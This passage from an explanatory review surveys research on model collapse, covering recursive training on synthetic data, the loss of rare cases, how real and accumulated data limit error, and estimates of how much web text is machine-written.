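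The team also trained models on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia together and had them generate each kind of text separately. Of the 21 properties that significantly predicted a loss in one kind of text, 18 were properties of that same kind of text. If the same is true of larger models, text from one part of the web could deteriorate while the rest stays much the same, and an average over all of it would show little change.

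The clearest evidence about rare cases comes from the senators' tweets. Over the generations, the share of neutral tweets rose while the shares of extreme left-wing and right-wing tweets fell. The shares of moderate tweets on both sides stayed roughly the same. The average political position would not reflect much of this, because it stays the same if both extremes shrink equally.

When the team varied the politics of the human tweets, the average did move. It became less extreme in chains that started far to the left or right, moved further left in chains that started moderately left, and crossed from right to left in chains that started moderately right. These shifts would fit a pull towards a single point somewhat left of centre, which may reflect the base models' own leanings, since each generation starts from a fresh base model.

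Kovač and colleagues measured declines in variety and quality, not the loss of tails in general. A sample of 250 texts will usually contain no example of something that occurs once in a thousand. Their measure of variety covers only meaning, so it could miss much of the decline in varied sentence structure that Guo's team found. They tested only English text, and only models small enough to fine-tune many hundreds of times.

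### Training that ignores confident predictions

*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that presents a new method for delaying collapse. This is very probably the same study as the preprint *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), because the method and headline figure match.

The idea starts from an observation about confidence. A fine-tuned language model gives higher probabilities to the words of its own text than to those of text it has not seen. In ordinary training, the loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues set the loss to zero wherever the model was already confident:

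$$L(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p \le \gamma \\ 0 & \text{if } p > \gamma \end{cases}$$

With truncated cross-entropy at a threshold $\gamma$ of 0.9, the model learns nothing from a token that it predicted with a probability above 90%.

A bell curve shows why this might counteract narrowing. Suppose that generating and refitting multiplies the variance by $\lambda$ each round, with $\lambda$ below 1. If we then fit the next curve only to points at least $a$ standard deviations from the centre, the variance grows by a factor of

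$$\eta(a) = 1 + \frac{a\,\phi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$ and $\Phi$ is the probability to the left of $a$. For $a = 0.1$, the rule leaves out the central 8% of the points and raises the variance by about 9%. That would offset a $\lambda$ of 0.92. The cut-off has to be right, though. In the team's simulation, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the narrowing, but a threshold of 0.80 could make the variance grow out of control. And a wider curve is no help with separate facts or words that have already disappeared from the data.

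Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested the method on two language models with about a billion parameters each, over six stages. At every stage, the latest model rewrote all the text from earlier stages, and the researchers added one new portion of human text. The share of human-written text therefore fell from 100% to about a sixth. They present this as a realistic case in which real and synthetic data accumulate together, but each rewritten text replaces its original in the training set.

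They tested grammar, common sense and knowledge of the training texts. In the knowledge test, the model had to give a true continuation of a passage a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for Llama 3.2 on Wikipedia text after the first and last stages:

| Test | Ordinary loss | Truncated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 75.1% → 63.3% | 76.8% → 63.6% |
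| Common sense | 58.5% → 45.7% | 61.8% → 48.4% |
| Knowledge of training texts | 64.0% → 69.2% | 64.8% → 71.4% |

The model with the truncated loss scored higher on every test at the end, but it had also scored higher at the start, before any training on synthetic data. Its scores on grammar and common sense fell by slightly more points than the other model's. The method did better on a mixture of Wikipedia, common-sense and mathematics texts, where the grammar score fell by 2 points instead of 4.

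Average knowledge scores rose under both methods, probably because each stage added new human text to learn from. The average hid a decline on the first portion of text, which the models had rewritten most often. Accuracy on that portion fell below 75% between the first and second rewriting under ordinary training, and after three rewritings with the truncated loss.

The headline figure comes from this one comparison, in which the truncated loss made the model last about 2.3 times as long before it fell below 75% on the oldest text. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) describes this as tolerating 2.3 times more synthetic data, and Parker describes it as tolerating a 2.3 times higher proportion. The preprint uses both descriptions, but the team did not test how high a proportion of synthetic data each method could withstand. The preprint's conclusion gives a different figure, 1.7. On this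 evidence, the method may delay the forgetting of old text, but it does not prevent a general decline. The team did not count rare cases separately in any of the tests.

### Predicting the loss of a rare type

Experimenters need to run hundreds of chains to estimate how likely a chain is to lose a rare type of item, and hundreds more whenever they change the share of real data. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) tried to reduce this computation by splitting each round into a part they could calculate exactly and a part they had to measure.

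The calculation gives the number of rare items in the next training set. Suppose that a set contains 40 real items, of which 5% are rare on average, and 88 items from a model that produces only 2% rare ones. The expected number of rare items is 3.8, and the chance of having none is $0.95^{40} \times 0.98^{88}$, or about 2%. What a network does with a given number of rare examples has to be measured, so the team trained many separate models for a single generation on such sets and recorded what they produced. The risk after six rounds of retraining is then

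$$R = \mu\, P_0 P_1 \cdots P_5\, h$$

Here $\mu$ lists the probabilities of the possible counts in the first training set. Each $P_t$ gives the chances of moving from one count to another in the next round, and $h$ gives the chance of failure for a model with a given count in its final training set. The forecasts need slightly more data than the title suggests, because the team also ran some short chains to get realistic starting models. The team fixed its forecasts before running the full chains that tested them.

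The image tests used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes and accessories. In the main test, T-shirts were common and bags made up 20% of the pictures. Each training set contained 128 pictures, some real and the rest generated by the previous model. In some chains, the team also added random noise to the synthetic pictures before retraining. The team counted a bag as typical if a classifier recognised it at least as confidently as the median real bag, and counted a chain as a failure if the share of typical bags fell below half its original level.

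In one setting with noise, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags after six rounds, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level, compared with 82% without noise. The noise had turned some T-shirts into pictures that the classifier labelled as bags, and typical bags into odd ones, so counting bags did not reveal the loss of typical ones. A measure of the overall distance between real and generated pictures rose from 12.3 to 20.5, but it could not show that typical bags were disappearing. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern more generally, with loss, perplexity and accuracy staying stable or improving while coverage of the tail of the distribution shrinks.

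The forecasts were close to the failure rates that the team later observed:

| Real pictures out of 128 | Noise | Observed failures | Forecast | If models copied proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| 72 | No | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The last column shows the estimated risk if each model reproduces the proportions in its training set, much like the perfect copier in the theory of repeated sampling. These estimates were too low every time, by between two-fifths and three-fifths. The networks in these image chains therefore added considerably to the loss from chance.

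Zhang and colleagues also tested ten kinds of generator on points in a plane. For nine of them, forecasts of the risk of losing the centre of the rare group were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, an image-generation method called DDIM, the average error was 16.4 points. DDIM's own errors built up from round to round, and by the sixth round nearly half of the points on the rare side were outliers. Models trained for a single generation could not have revealed this. Changing how DDIM generated points cut the average forecast error to 4.9 points.

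The forecasts also depend on taking measurements under the right conditions. When the team used measurements from pictures without noise to predict a chain with noise, they forecast a failure rate of 9%, but the actual rate was 35%. Chance losses are far more likely with training sets of 128 items than with a large data set. The team also knew in advance which rare type to count, whereas a language model's training text contains a vast number of rare facts and phrases that nobody has listed.

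## How the amount of real data changes the outcome

Zhang and colleagues' image chains failed far less often when more of each training set was real. Researchers mostly agree that real data help, but they disagree about how much is enough, whether the data must be new, and whether "enough" means that errors stop growing or that they keep falling.

### Three loops and a disputed curve

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024; preprint July 2023) compared three "loops", or ways to train a chain of image generators. In the fully synthetic loop, every model after the first trains only on the output of earlier models. In the synthetic augmentation loop, every model also trains on the same fixed set of real data. In the fresh data loop, every model trains on new real data as well as synthetic data.

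"MAD" stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. A chain goes MAD if the expected distance between the model's distribution and the real one grows by any amount over the generations.

The team's main experiment used photographs of faces and a StyleGAN2 generator, which they trained from scratch in every generation. They tracked the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between generated and real faces, as well as precision and recall. Precision measures quality, roughly as the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall measures variety, roughly as the share of real pictures that the generator could have produced. In the fully synthetic loop, a faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces grew stronger with each generation, and all three measures got worse.

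Developers often make a generator favour typical pictures because these look better. When Alemohammad's team did this, precision rose but recall fell even faster. They saw the same trade-off with handwritten digits, which were illegible by the tenth generation without this preference. The digits stayed legible with it, but the range of handwriting shrank to little more than one version of each digit.

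Alemohammad's and Gerstgrasser's teams interpret the same curve from the augmentation loop in opposite ways. Every training set in the loop included real faces, which slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Alemohammad's team concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays an inevitable loss of quality or variety.

Much of this disagreement comes from differing definitions. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reserve "model collapse" in their theory for a test error that grows without limit, and they note that a chain can go MAD without meeting that condition. A later paper from Alemohammad's group, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), similarly calls a chain "mitigated" if its error levels off above the first model's, and fully MAD if the error keeps growing. The face curve rose and then levelled off, so by that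 standard it shows mitigation, at least over the few generations tested, and "inevitable" describes the rise in error but not a continuing decline in quality.

Only the fresh data loop avoided a decline in quality and variety, provided each generation included enough new real data. Under that condition, the chain's eventual state did not depend on the model it started from.

### Experiments with accumulating data

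Gerstgrasser's team tested whether a chain of models needs new real data if it keeps the old data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. In one set of chains the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other they were added to them. The team pre-trained a new model from scratch in every generation, which answers one of the objections to the OPT-125m experiment.

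Test loss rose steadily when the team replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. This held for every model size and for sampling temperatures of both 0.3 and 1.0, although replacement degraded the models faster at the lower temperature. By the eighth round of replacement, the largest model was producing nonsense such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". With accumulated data, models at the third to fifth rounds still wrote coherent stories.

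Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on, so the team ran chains in which each model trained only on the previous model's output, but with as much data as in the accumulated set. Test loss still rose, though more slowly than with a fixed-size set, so keeping the old data helped beyond making the training set larger.

The use of TinyStories limits how far this experiment applies to ordinary text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the "real" data in these chains are synthetic too. The stories also use the language of a kindergarten child, so they contain few rare words or facts that a model could lose.

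The results were less uniform outside language, where replacing data did not always make test loss grow steadily. The team trained eight generations of GeoDiff, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, starting from 40,000 shapes of drug-like molecules. With accumulated data, test loss stayed roughly constant. With replaced data, it jumped in the first generation trained on synthetic shapes and hardly rose after that.

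Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image-generating models called variational autoencoders on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of celebrities. When generated images replaced the earlier data, the models ended up producing one face over and over. When the generated images were added to the earlier data instead, test loss still rose, but much more slowly. The faces continued to vary in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. The researchers mention an earlier study in which a different image model, trained on a much smaller data set, deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated, but they don't explain why the results differed.

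### Why accumulation limits the error

Gerstgrasser's team explain the difference with linear regression, building on earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. Each item consists of $d$ input numbers $x$ and a label $y = x \cdot w^* + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the unknown rule $w^*$ from $T$ real items. Its expected squared error on new items, not counting the noise in their labels, is

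$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

In each later round, the latest model labels the same inputs again, with new random noise. Fitting a rule to these labels gives the previous estimate $\hat w_{n-1}$ plus a new error $e_n$. If the new labels replace the old ones, then

$$\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + e_n$$

The errors are independent and equally large on average, so their squares add up, and the $n$th model has an expected error of $nE_1$.

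If the labels accumulate, the $n$th model trains on $n$ batches. Because all the batches have the same inputs, a fit to all of them is simply the average of the separate fits. The $n-1$ older batches average to $\hat w_{n-1}$, and the newest on its own gives $\hat w_{n-1} + e_n$. The new estimate is therefore

$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + \hat w_{n-1} + e_n}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

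Each new error now counts for only $1/n$ of its size, or $1/n^2$ after squaring:

$$E_n = E_1\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1$$

With 10 inputs, 111 items per batch and noise of variance 1, the first model's error is 0.1. The tenth model's error is 1.0 under replacement and about 0.155 under accumulation.

The bound limits how far the error can grow, but the synthetic data did not improve accuracy. The tenth model trained on ten times as many items as the first, yet its error is 55% higher. Ten batches of real data would have reduced the error to about 0.009. The error also grows with every generation, however slightly, so this chain goes MAD by Alemohammad's definition but avoids collapse by Gerstgrasser's.

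The same reasoning applies to the chains in which the newest model generates a fully synthetic training set that grows with each generation. The $n$th squared error then has a weight of $1/n$. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ reaches 2.9 at the tenth model and has no upper limit, though it grows only logarithmically. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the analysis from linear regression to exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the bell curve, and to common estimators such as the median and logistic regression.

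Full accumulation takes more and more computing, because every model has to train on more data than the last. A developer with a fixed amount of computing might keep all the data but train each model on a random sample of it, which is close to what Vu and colleagues think developers do. We can work out the effect for the simplest case, a model that estimates one average from $T$ items whose spread is known. Each round now adds error from both the random noise in the new data and seeing only part of the collection. The tenth model's error is about 2.6 times the first model's, and the long-run limit is $3 \times \pi^2/6 - 2$, or about 2.9 times. Sampling therefore roughly doubles the error compared with full accumulation, but the error still doesn't grow without limit.

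### A fixed share of real data

The mixing case needs only a small change to the same calculation. Suppose that every training set has $M$ items, of which a share $r$ are new real ones, and that the model treats them all alike. On average, the real items pull the estimate back to the true value, while the synthetic items repeat the last model's mistake. A fraction $1-r$ of the old mistake survives each round, and new sampling noise with variance $\sigma^2/M$ comes on top. The error variance $V$ therefore follows

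$$V_{t+1} = (1-r)^2\, V_t + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

and settles at

$$V = \frac{1}{1-(1-r)^2} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

The first factor is the ratio of the long-run error to the error of a model trained on $M$ real items. It is about 1.3 if 50% of the items are real, 5.3 if 10% are, and 50 if 1% are.

The long-run error is larger if every round reuses the same real items, because their sampling error never averages out. With the same 100 real items in every set of 1,000, the error is 14.7 times that of a model trained on 1,000 real items. Training on the 100 real items alone would give a factor of 10, so adding synthetic data makes the model worse. With 100 new real items per round, mixing gives a factor of 5.3, which is lower than the factor of 10 from using only the latest 100.

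This table compares the arrangements for the estimate of one average, with 1,000 items per batch. The errors are multiples of the first model's.

| Training data after the first model | Items used by the tenth model | Tenth model's error | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1,000 | 10 | No limit |
| Newest model's output only, in growing amounts | 10,000 | 2.9 | No limit, but very slow growth |
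| Mix, the same 100 real items each time | 1,000 | 8.4 | 14.7 |
| Mix, 100 new real items each time | 1,000 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Accumulate, train on a random 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Accumulate, train on everything | 10,000 | 1.55 | 1.64 |

Accumulation with a random sample does better than either kind of mixing, even though the share of real data in its collection keeps shrinking. It benefits from keeping the output of early models, which made smaller mistakes because they trained on mostly real data.

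The gap between fixed and new real data in this calculation agrees with Alemohammad's findings, but Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, came to a more hopeful conclusion about fixed data. They consider a chain in which every model trains on all the original real data plus $\lambda$ synthetic items for each real one. They prove that the chain returns to the best available model after a small disturbance if

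$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{L\varepsilon}{a}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the best available model and the real distribution, while $L$ and $a$ describe how sensitive the fit is to changes in the data and the parameters. If the model can represent the data perfectly, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the condition allows up to one synthetic item for every two real ones. A poorer model tolerates less. (The paper's conclusion gives the limit as 1, but the proof supports 1/2.)

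The theorem assumes unlimited data and a starting model already close to the best one. With finite data, Bertrand's team prove only that the chain probably stays near the best model. Their condition is sufficient for stability but perhaps not necessary. For the simple average, each round multiplies a disturbance by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is less than 1, so training is stable with any finite amount of synthetic data.

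Their experiments used photographs of faces and CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small pictures of objects and animals. With EDM, a diffusion model that generates a picture by removing noise step by step, the CIFAR-10 chains were stable even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. The face chains were stable only with fewer than one synthetic picture for every two real ones. Every chain with no real data deteriorated. Even in the stable chains, the precision of the EDM models fell over the rounds while their recall rose.

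Bertrand and colleagues point out that this contradicts Alemohammad's view that a chain needs fresh real data. But the experiments differ. Bertrand's team continued training the previous model in each generation, while Alemohammad's team started from scratch, and the two teams used different kinds of generator. A chain that continues from a good model and keeps all its real data has less opportunity to drift. Neither team varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered.

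### How little real data is enough

The most optimistic result seems to be that of Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025). In *Lost in Retraining*, they find that for exponential families, adding a single real data point to each training set can prevent collapse, however much synthetic data the set contains.

Without outside data, the models in their theory drift until they can represent only a few possibilities. One of their examples is the Ising model, in which units each point up or down. If the units act independently and the model trains only on its own output, they all end up pointing the same way. In simulations with ten units and 50 synthetic items per round, adding one outside item each round prevented this over ten million rounds. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters from becoming extreme, can also prevent it, though not in every model.

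"Prevent" has a narrow meaning here. The parameters never stop moving, but in the long run they follow a stable distribution instead of getting stuck at an extreme. For a chain with $m$ real items per round and no regularisation, this distribution is

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-2m\,D(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model with parameters $\theta$ is from the real distribution $q$. Collapse in this sense occurs when no such distribution exists, because the probabilities cannot add up to 1.

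The formula does not contain the number of synthetic items. For the average of a bell curve with a known width, it gives a long-run error variance of $\sigma^2/(2m)$, the same as for an average of $2m$ real items. With one real item per round, the model is therefore only as accurate as if it had seen two real items in total, even if every training set also contains a million synthetic ones. The chain avoids collapse, but the model is still poor, with an estimate that is typically off by about 0.7 standard deviations.

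The mixing formula gives almost the same answer when the real share is small. With 100 new real items in a set of 1,000, the long-run accuracy equals that of an average of 190 real items. In this theory, the number of new real items matters, and the percentage means little on its own. A real share of 0.1% would be ruinous in a set of 1,000 items, because it would be only one item, but in a trillion tokens it would be a billion tokens of real text.

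In that chain, each model is trained only on the latest data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, examine what happens when all the data is kept and some of each new batch is real. They write that earlier studies of fresh real data either discarded old data or assumed that developers could separate real items from synthetic ones. They fit a bell curve, in any number of dimensions, to all the items without distinguishing real from synthetic.

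Let $r_t$ be the real share of the batch added in round $t$, and $w_t$ the batch's share of everything collected so far. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the fitted curve converges to the real one if, and only if,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\, w_t = \infty$$

The product $r_t w_t$ is the fraction of the whole collection that is both new and real. If all batches are the same size, $w_t$ is roughly $1/t$. Any constant real share above zero, even 1%, then passes the test, because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit and still does when multiplied by 0.01. A share that shrinks like $1/\log t$ also passes, but one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ does not. If the collection doubles in every round, each batch makes up half of it, and even a real share of $1/t$ is enough.

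Turgeman and Tirer say a chain avoids collapse only if its error falls to zero, which is a stricter standard than Gerstgrasser's team uses. A chain that keeps its earlier data but adds only synthetic data after the first round fails this test, while Gerstgrasser's team count it as avoiding collapse. The two results are compatible because, although the error never falls to zero, Turgeman and Tirer also prove that the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its starting value.

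Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. If more than half of each batch is real, the error falls about as fast as it would with real data alone. Below that, the recursion for the mean implies that the error variance shrinks roughly as $t^{-2r}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds and $r$ is a constant real share. Halving the error variance takes twice as many rounds with only real data, but 32 times as many with a real share of 10%. Turgeman and Tirer see this as a reason to keep working on methods that detect synthetic data. They also retrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with different real shares and report results in line with the theory.

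These guarantees depend on assumptions about the model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, for models fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. The proof requires standard technical assumptions and a sample size that grows slowly with the number of rounds. The paper also constructs cases where the same method works perfectly on real data but collapses arbitrarily fast once synthetic data are added. These cases are artificial, and no one has yet established exactly which assumptions a model must satisfy to avoid collapse.

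### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a much gloomier result. If a fixed share of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the training set eventually stops improving the model. In the paper's first version, as little as 1% synthetic data can have this effect, while *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%. The mathematics sets no minimum share of synthetic data, so either figure can serve as an example.

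The setting is again linear regression, with $d$ inputs and $n$ training items in total. A share $p$ of the items has labels from a rule that differs from the true one, and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the two rules' labels. If there are many more items than inputs, the test error is approximately

$$E_{test} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

The second term arises because, with plenty of data, the fitted rule approaches a weighted average of the true rule and the wrong one. Its error is then a fraction $p$ of the difference between the two rules, and squaring that gives $p^2c^2$. More data of the same composition cannot reduce this term.

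The size of the floor depends heavily on $p$. These values assume $\sigma^2 = c^2 = 1$, which the paper treats as synthetic data of very low quality:

| Synthetic share | Floor under the error | Items per input at which the floor equals the ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |

With 0.1% synthetic data, the error stops falling only after a million items per input, when it has reached a millionth of the noise variance. A developer would notice the effect of a 10% share far sooner. "Strong" in the title refers to how generally the error floor appears, not how much damage it does.

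Giving synthetic items less weight helps only up to a point. Dohmatob's team show that the best weight for them approaches zero as the data grow, which amounts to throwing them away. This assumes that the developer can tell which items are synthetic.

The team also tested the idea on neural networks. With handwritten digits, the gains from more data slowed and then stopped as the synthetic share rose. The evidence for language models is weaker. The team trained GPT-2 models on a mixture of children's stories, some written by a GPT-2 model and the rest from an "original" set written by a larger language model. Even moderate amounts of the GPT-2 stories slowed the improvement. The team expect a plateau or a much poorer scaling law to follow, but they did not observe a plateau.

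Using a larger model sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Among GPT-2 models the team trained only on synthetic stories, deeper models did better than shallower ones when trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens, but worse when trained on more than 30 billion. In the theory, larger models tend to do worse when the synthetic data are poor, although a model that is very large compared with its data set can become more robust again.

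### Why the results are compatible

Dohmatob's error floor is consistent with Turgeman and Tirer's proof that any constant share of real data is enough, because the two results assume different sources of synthetic data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic data come from a rule that stays equally wrong as the training set grows. In Turgeman and Tirer's chain, the latest model generates them, and its mistakes shrink as real data come in.

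We can see the effect by letting the generator improve in Dohmatob's formula too, as the paper does in a scheme with several rounds. Each model's error becomes the $c^2$ of the next round:

$$c_{t+1}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c_t^2$$

The error settles at $\sigma^2 d/n$ multiplied by $1/(1-p^2)$. It no longer has a floor, and doubling the data again halves it, provided the new real data double too. With 90% synthetic data the multiplier is 5.3, the same as the average with a real share of 10%.

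A developer who trains on web text faces a mix of both situations. Some of the synthetic text comes from new models, which may be improving. But old text from weaker models stays online, and any mistake that all the models share would persist like the fixed wrong rule. Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data more broadly than usual, as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. By that definition, careless human labels would produce the same floor.

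*Strong Model Collapse* and Gerstgrasser's regression result disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. In Gerstgrasser's chain of models, the accumulated training set grows forever, but the error never falls below the first model's. Dohmatob's team would call that collapse because more data bring no improvement, while Gerstgrasser's team say collapse is avoided because the error stays below a fixed limit. That limit is reassuring to a developer who wants to know whether the next model will be usable, but not to one who is counting on ten times more data to produce a better model.

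### What happens to rare cases

None of these theorems covers rare cases directly. A regression has a fixed list of inputs, and a bell curve has only a centre and a width, so neither contains a rare disease or an unusual word that could vanish. To see how each arrangement affects rare cases, we can return to the model that copies frequencies exactly, with 1,000 equally likely cases and 1,000 items per batch. The first training set contains only real data and misses 37% of the cases.

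| Training data after the first model | Cases missing in the long run |
|---|---|
| Replace | All but one |
| Mix, the same 100 real items each time | About 90% |
| Mix, 100 new real items each time | About 67% at any time, though not always the same ones |
| Accumulate, with no new real data | 37%, permanently |
| Accumulate, with 100 new real items per batch | None eventually; about 5% after 20 further rounds |

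(For the accumulating chains, "missing" means absent from everything collected so far.)

A fixed set of real data preserves only the cases it contains. A hundred real items cover about 95 of the 1,000 cases, and the others eventually disappear. New real data can bring back a lost case, but synthetic data cannot in this model. Accumulating data prevents further losses from the collection but cannot restore cases lost in the first round. An AI model trained on only a sample of the collection may still miss a case that the collection contains.

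Real data can prevent collapse and still leave a model's estimate of a rare event badly wrong. Jangjoo's team give an example using a Poisson model, which counts how often an event happens. One real item per round keeps the estimated rate from getting stuck at zero. But if the event happens on average once in 20 items, then according to their formula the estimate would be right on average but more than a hundred times too low at least half the time. Occasional bursts, in which the model greatly overestimates the event, make up the difference.

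In practice, neural networks can also lose rare features that are still in their training data. The CelebA photographs of people with glasses remained in every accumulated training set, yet the later autoencoders seemed to stop generating glasses. Sampling theory cannot explain this, because the examples never disappeared. Training probably favoured the features that most faces share, and each generation of synthetic faces made those features more dominant.

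## How much machine-written text is on the web and in training data

The effect of synthetic data on a model depends partly on how much of it there is, so researchers have tried to measure the machine-written share of the web. Recent estimates range from 7% to 35%. They differ mostly because the researchers counted different things, though one large gap has no clear explanation. Researchers know much less about how much of this text ends up in training sets.

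### Estimates from web archives

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, or 490,000 pages in all. They used Open Pangram, a freely available language model trained to recognise machine-written text, to score each page from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a sign of AI writing or editing.

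Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran the same detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages from the same archive. They then corrected the results for the detector's errors and for differences between their sample and the whole crawl.

The other two studies looked at websites. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial version of Pangram to test the earliest saved copies of pages in the Internet Archive. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for sites where most of the text was machine-written, judging each site by 15 of its pages.

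| Study | What it counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with signs of AI writing or editing | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with AI-written or AI-edited text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, only pages entirely in English | August 2026 | 32.8% |
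| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites with AI-written or AI-assisted text | First half of 2025 | Up to 35% |
| He and Govindan | English sites with mostly machine-written text | 2020 to July 2026 | 7.3% |
| He and Govindan | The same, only sites first archived in the first half of 2025 | First half of 2025 | 25.0% |

Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of text written by machines grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

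Machine-written text is much more common on commercial sites than on institutional ones. In Pew's samples from 2026, about 9% of .com pages showed signs of it, compared with 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay's team found higher rates in the same order, with 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org and about 6% for .edu and .gov. They also estimate a rate of 27.5% for sites with the fewest important links to them, compared with 11.6% for the best-connected sites. A developer who favours universities, public bodies and well-known sites will therefore probably collect a smaller share of synthetic text than the overall rates.

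### Why the figures differ

A crawl includes many pages older than ChatGPT, so the machine-written share is much lower across a whole crawl than among new pages. This accounts for most of the difference between Pew's 10% and 35%, and between the two figures from He and Govindan. If a third of new pages continue to be machine-written, the share across all pages will keep rising even if AI use doesn't increase.

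Pew's 35% is less certain than its 10%, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. These pages are not a random sample, and probably include a larger share of articles and blog posts than the web as a whole. The match with the 35% found by Dolezal and colleagues may also be partly a coincidence. Their figure describes new sites in 2025, while Pew's covers everything published since late 2022, including the first months after ChatGPT's release, when machine-written text was much rarer.

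The studies also differ in whether they count text that a person wrote and an AI edited. Three include it, while He and Govindan try to exclude it. When they had language models polish the text of 328 human-written sites, their method misclassified only one to three sites in each trial. The distinction matters for model collapse because the theory describes text generated by a model, and a lightly edited page keeps much of what its author wrote.

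None of these percentages is a share of words, which is closer to what matters in training. Visokay's team found AI text on 30.2% of long pages and 15.2% of short ones, so counting words instead of pages would raise the figure. Counting only the machine-written parts of edited pages would lower it.

### How detector errors shift an estimate

Suppose a detector catches 72% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones. Visokay and colleagues measured roughly these rates for Open Pangram, the first on a standard set of English test texts and the second on English web pages from before 2022. In a sample of 10,000 pages, the detector would then give these results:

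| Machine-written pages | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 720 | 405 | 11.3% |
| 3,000 | 2,160 | 315 | 24.8% |

False alarms make the estimate too high when machine-written text is rare, and missed pages make it too low when such text is common. In the middle row, the estimated total is nearly right, but more than a third of the flagged pages are human-written.

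If we know both error rates, we can work back to the true share $p$. With $s$ for the share of machine-written pages that the detector catches, $f$ for the share of human pages it wrongly flags, and $r$ for the share of all pages flagged,

$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

This correction explains little of the gap between Pew's 10% for English pages and the 32.8% reported by Visokay's team. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72% of machine-written pages, the true share in Pew's July 2026 sample was about 13%. The detector would have had to miss about 70% of machine-written pages for the true share to be 32.8%. That seems unlikely, since Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector and got similar totals.

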